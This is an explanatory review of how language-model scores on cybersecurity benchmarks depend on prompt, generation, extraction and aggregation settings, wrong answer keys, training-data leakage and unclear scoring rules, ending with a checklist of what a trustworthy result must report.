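A reported score can depend on the test almost as much as on the model. In a 2026 audit of security benchmarks, repairing one setting raised a model's score from 0.3% to 81.4%, and running every test the same way changed the ranking of nearly every model. Scores can also be too high because the model saw the answers during training. Many scores are still useful, but readers need to know how the researchers produced them to interpret them.

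### A benchmark as a chain of steps

A benchmark looks like a list of questions with an answer key, but its score comes from five steps. Researchers choose the questions and reference answers, put each question into a prompt and have the model generate a reply. Software then extracts an answer from the reply and scores it, and finally combines the results into one number. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* writes this as a nested function:

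$$\text{score}(m)=A\big(E(I(m,P(D)))\big)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $D$ the data, $P$ the prompt, $I$ the generation of replies, $E$ the extraction and scoring of answers, and $A$ the final aggregation. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a fault in any step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The researchers audited eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four models trained for security. They compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code, changed one setting at a time where possible, and found 15 kinds of fault:

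| Step | Fault | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly all questions test recall, or nearly all test analysis | Over 95% of questions, in five benchmarks |
| Data | The reference answer is wrong | 23.8% of 998 suspect questions |
| Prompt | A placeholder in the prompt confuses the model | 90.9 points |
| Prompt | The wording suggests one answer when several are right | One letter given for 33.0% of such questions |
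| Prompt | The model's style of reply doesn't fit the template | 48 points |
| Generation | A stop signal ends the reply too early | 85.9 points |
| Generation | The output limit is too low | 81 points |
| Generation | Paper and code use different randomness settings | 40 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Different rules find different answers in one reply | 79.7 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Unreadable replies drop out of the total | 99.8 points |
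| Extraction and scoring | One test measures error and a similar one accuracy | 5 ranks |
| Extraction and scoring | Prompts with and without examples or reasoning | 40 points |
| Aggregation | Option probabilities replace written answers | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Tests give different credit for related threat groups | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Percentages with different totals are compared | 90.5 points |

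Every benchmark had at least two of these faults. Some effects are less certain because the researchers couldn't isolate the fault. In those cases, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones, so part of the gap may be a real difference in ability. The faults also overlap, since the 90.5-point gap in the last row comes partly from the same dropped replies as the 99.8-point gap.

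Even a placeholder in the prompt can distort a score. The CyberMetric benchmark tells models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 repeated the placeholder instead of replacing it with a letter on 404 of 500 questions. Cisco's Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. After the placeholder was removed and the other steps were standardized, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

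RedSage-Bench has a similar fault in the generation step. Its code cuts off a model's output at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning before the answer. Every reply was therefore empty, and the model scored 0%. Without the cutoff, it scored 85.9%.

Software may also cut long inputs short. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions in their test data were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit for small models. If the flaw lies beyond the limit, the model has to classify the function without the flawed code in its input.

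### Three misleading results

In one CTIBench task, models must match 1,000 vulnerabilities with their weakness types. The extraction software found a weakness type in only two of Gemma-4's replies, and both were right. Another 945 replies contained text but no weakness type. The released code drops replies from which no weakness type was extracted before it calculates accuracy, so Gemma-4 scored 100% (2 of 2) instead of 0.2% (2 of 1,000).

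Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when the researchers standardized the whole procedure, so neither earlier figure shows how well it recognizes weakness types. The 0.2% is still the right figure for someone who plans to use the exact setup that produced it, because 998 replies would be useless. On a similar task in the SECURE benchmark, the security model Primus-Nemotron scored 100% over its readable replies, 9.4% over all questions and 94.1% under the standardized procedure. In both cases, reporting the number of unreadable replies would have revealed the problem.

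Counting unreadable replies as wrong isn't always simple either. AthenaBench converts the average error in a model's CVSS scores into a percentage:

$$\text{score}=100\times\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average error}}{7.7}\right)$$

Its code also drops unreadable vectors. When the researchers counted each one as an error of 10 points, the models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 percentage points, and Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to zero. This penalty is harsh because an average error of 7.7 gives a score of zero, so a model with 77% unreadable replies would get zero even if all its other answers were perfect.

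GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, which limits replies to five tokens. That is enough for the letters of a multiple-choice answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 doesn't accept limits below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark's software saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D, and a few of the letters it found matched the right answers by chance. Reading a few of the saved replies would have revealed the fault. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

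In CTIBench's CVSS task, the prompt requires the vector on the last line, but the code accepts the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench's code checks only the last line. The researchers applied both rules to the same 10,000 replies, 1,000 from each model. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 replies, and the rules gave different results for 30.4% of those, or 21.7% of all 10,000.

In one of these replies, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then wrote unrelated text about a course. The first rule counted the reply as correct, while the second counted it as containing no answer. The two rules gave different results for 96.5% of the 513 Primus-Merged replies in which at least one rule found a vector. They gave different results for only one Sonnet 4.6 reply and for no GPT-5.4 replies.

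These faults affect models that follow formatting instructions closely less than other models. Under the standard procedure, GPT-5.4's score changed by about three points or less on 20 of the 23 tasks. The largest distortions mostly affect smaller or open models, which security teams are also most likely to run on their own computers.

### Rankings under a standard procedure

The standard procedure kept each benchmark's questions and reference answers but used the same rules for prompts, generation and scoring where possible. GPT-5.4 extracted and graded the answers, and unreadable replies counted as wrong. Nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

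GPT-5.4 was the exception only because the researchers seem to have used its repaired score on SecEval. Their published rank changes add up only if it started in first place on that test. With its original score of 0.3%, it would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved by at least three ranks.

The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions. All four models trained for security fell by three to seven places, while Gemma-4 rose by six. A team that picked a specialized model by its original rank would have picked it partly because of the test settings. With so few questions, each score is uncertain by up to about 7.5 points either way. But when the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places on any benchmark kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

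On five of the eight benchmarks, changes to prompts and generation reordered the models more than the change in answer extraction did, so better extraction alone would not have prevented the reordering. Other researchers can use saved replies to check the scoring, but not to recover answers that the prompt or generation setup prevented the model from producing.

Two tests of the same skill can also rank models differently. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overall relationship. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a tau of 0.29 between the CVSS tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench. With ten models, about 29 of the 45 pairs would be in the same order and 16 reversed.

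That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. In the original scores it lists for the two tasks, 35 pairs are in the same order, nine are reversed and one is tied, which gives a tau of about 0.58. The lower figure may come from a stricter measure, such as whether the model got the whole vector right. Agreement on naming threat groups was also low, at 0.24, but those tests have only 50 and 100 questions, so chance could explain part of the disagreement.

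The researchers also conclude that most of the 23 tasks measure much the same ability, because a single factor explains 95% of the variation in scores. However, they seem to have standardized the scores within each model. If so, the factor mostly reflects that the same tasks are hard for every model, and it is little evidence of whether the tasks rank the models alike.

### Errors in the answer key

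Some of the reference answers are wrong. One question in RedSage-Bench asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the answer key lists 60.

To find such errors, the researchers flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the key. A language model that could search authoritative sources checked 998 of them. It classified the key as wrong and the models as right in 238 cases (23.8%), the key as correct in 653, both as wrong in 16, and 91 as uncertain. Two people then reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

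The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions, which the researchers selected because they looked suspicious, so it can't be taken as the error rate for the whole test. The 238 errors are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any error where the models agree with the answer key or split their votes, but the audit gives no way to estimate it.

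### Limits of the audit

The audit covers only eight benchmarks and ten models, all in cybersecurity. Each main result comes from a single run, so the researchers can't say how much scores would vary if the models answered again. They also did not examine whether the questions measure skills analysts need, which a test can fail to do even if its scores are repeatable.

The standard procedure's ranking also depends on scoring choices that people could reasonably make differently, such as whether to give partial credit for naming a closely related threat group.

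Another concern is that GPT-5.4, the grader, was also one of the models tested. Sonnet 4.6 regraded the replies of the nine models other than itself, including GPT-5.4, and agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored itself only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 scored it. People judged GPT-5.4's grading correct for 113 of 120 deliberately difficult replies.

### When the model has seen the answers

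Even a sound procedure gives a misleading score if the model learned the test answers during training, a problem called data leakage. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security, and judged that leakage was present in 20 and likely in another 27. Only ten of those papers discussed it. "Likely" usually means that the test data was online before the model's training data ended, which doesn't prove that the model learned from it.

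To measure how leaked test data affects scores, one study added test examples to the fine-tuning data of models that detect vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 8 to 11 points, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

The simplest way for a test to leak answers is to include an identifier in the prompt. Jafarikhah and colleagues left CVE numbers out of their main test for this reason, and they criticize an earlier study for including them. Splitting the data at random, as VLAI's developers did, can also leak answers when near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. Malware collections carry a similar risk because many files are slight variants of one program.

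Old public material is harder to deal with. Chawla and Prasad's main malware collection dates from 2017, and the threat reports that Mezzi and colleagues used describe campaigns from 2008 to 2020. By Evertz and colleagues' standard, leakage is likely in both cases, but it's unclear how much it raised the scores. A model may have read about a piece of malware without being able to recognize its decompiled code, and the models that Mezzi and colleagues tested recalled few CVEs when they had no report to read. A similar memory test for decompiled malware would show whether results on old files are too high.

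### What a split by date can fix

Training on older data and testing on newer data prevents some of this leakage. Dixit and colleagues split their vulnerabilities between 2023 and 2024, using the year in each identifier. Some test descriptions may still resemble older ones, but that is fair, because a model in real use would have the older ones too. The split also tests how well the model handles change, since the 2024 vulnerabilities belong to 512 weakness types and the training set has only 464.

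Even this split doesn't exactly match the data available at the end of 2023. An organization can reserve a CVE number in one year and publish the entry in the next, so some of the training entries may have come out during 2024. The ratings also come from an October 2026 copy of the database, so they include any corrections analysts made after 2023.

The more serious limitation is that a split by date usually covers only the fine-tuning data. Such a split works for Phi-3.5-mini, whose original training data ended before 2024. But the original training data of a model from late 2026 could include the 2024 vulnerabilities and their official scores. Fine-tuning that model only on entries from 2022 and 2023 would not remove that knowledge.

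For such a model, the test material has to be newer than the model, so each test set is useful for only a short time, and every new one needs its own reference answers. One solution is to record a model's predictions before the official answers exist, as VLAI's developers did, though researchers then have to wait for the results.

### Can other researchers repeat the scoring?

Hakim and Song examined 12 publications on extracting linked facts from threat reports, such as which group uses which tool. If a system extracts "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" and the reference answer is "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", scoring it requires a matching rule to decide whether the tool names are close enough and whether "uses" means the same as "deployed". Only five publications explained their rule well enough for others to reimplement it. Three mentioned a type of similarity but left out necessary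 details, and Hakim and Song could not find a rule in the other four.

Hakim and Song's result concerns the scoring rules. They did not try to run the systems, although Qian describes the result as showing that only five of 12 could be re-run. The result may be slightly too pessimistic, because one person read each publication once and some of the missing rules may appear in released code.

They also scored saved results from ten systems on the same 50 reports, using eight different rules. For 11 of the 45 pairs of systems, which one scored higher depended on the rule. GraphRAG scored zero when every part of a fact had to match exactly, and 41.4% when the relation between the two names didn't count. Exact matching is a poor rule for systems that describe relations in their own words, so some of these reversals may matter little in practice. All ten systems used the same underlying language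 model, so this is a good way to compare the rules, but it doesn't establish which system is best.

A system's published score can also be much higher than its score under a common scoring rule. CTIKG, one of the extraction systems, has a reported precision of 91.9% under its developers' rule, but 51.2% under the rule that Hakim and Song applied to both CTIKG and their own system.

No automatic rule is clearly right. Hakim and Song tested ten rules on 378 cases that human reviewers had already decided, and the rules agreed with the reviewers 60% to 71% of the time. A language model acting as judge agreed 86% of the time, but Hakim and Song cite a study of biomedical texts in which eight such judges were right less than half the time.

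They also found a fault in their own software. It had pooled the facts from all reports before matching them, so a fact extracted from one report could count as correct because it appeared in the reference for another. This inflated the number of correct answers by 6.4%.

Repeating the model's part of an experiment is difficult too. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers they examined did not identify the model precisely enough. Versions can differ greatly. In one test, a version of GPT-4 found 82% of hateful social media posts, while a later version found 41%. Some companies also no longer let researchers control randomness. One model that Hakim and Song tried accepted a low-randomness setting but reproduced fewer than two-fifths of its extracted facts when they repeated the prompt.

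### What a trustworthy result must state

A reader needs enough information to repeat the test and to see which choices affected the score. For a language model in security, that means:

- **The model:** its exact version, when the researchers ran it and when its training data ended.
- **The data:** which items they tested, how they chose them, the dates of the items, and where the reference answers came from.
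- **The prompt and generation settings:** the full prompt, the output limit, any stop signals, and how much of the input the software cut.
- **The extraction rule:** working code, the number of unreadable replies, and how those replies count.
- **The scoring rule:** how it treats aliases and partly correct answers, and how much the score changes under another reasonable rule.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of test items, the variation between runs, and the score of a simple baseline on the same items.

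Benchmark documentation often leaves out many of the test settings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks. Of these 72 settings, the documentation omitted 36 and contradicted the released materials on another eight.

Dixit and colleagues come close to meeting the standard. They published both prompts, identified the exact copy of the database they used, and disclosed that they shortened the longest 1.4% of test descriptions. They also reported that all of the fine-tuned model's replies were readable, and released their predictions for every vulnerability so that anyone can apply another scoring rule. The main gap is that they did not measure the variation between training runs.

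A security team can't fill such gaps from a published score. Hakim and Song recommend that teams test candidate tools on their own documents and score the results under at least two rules.
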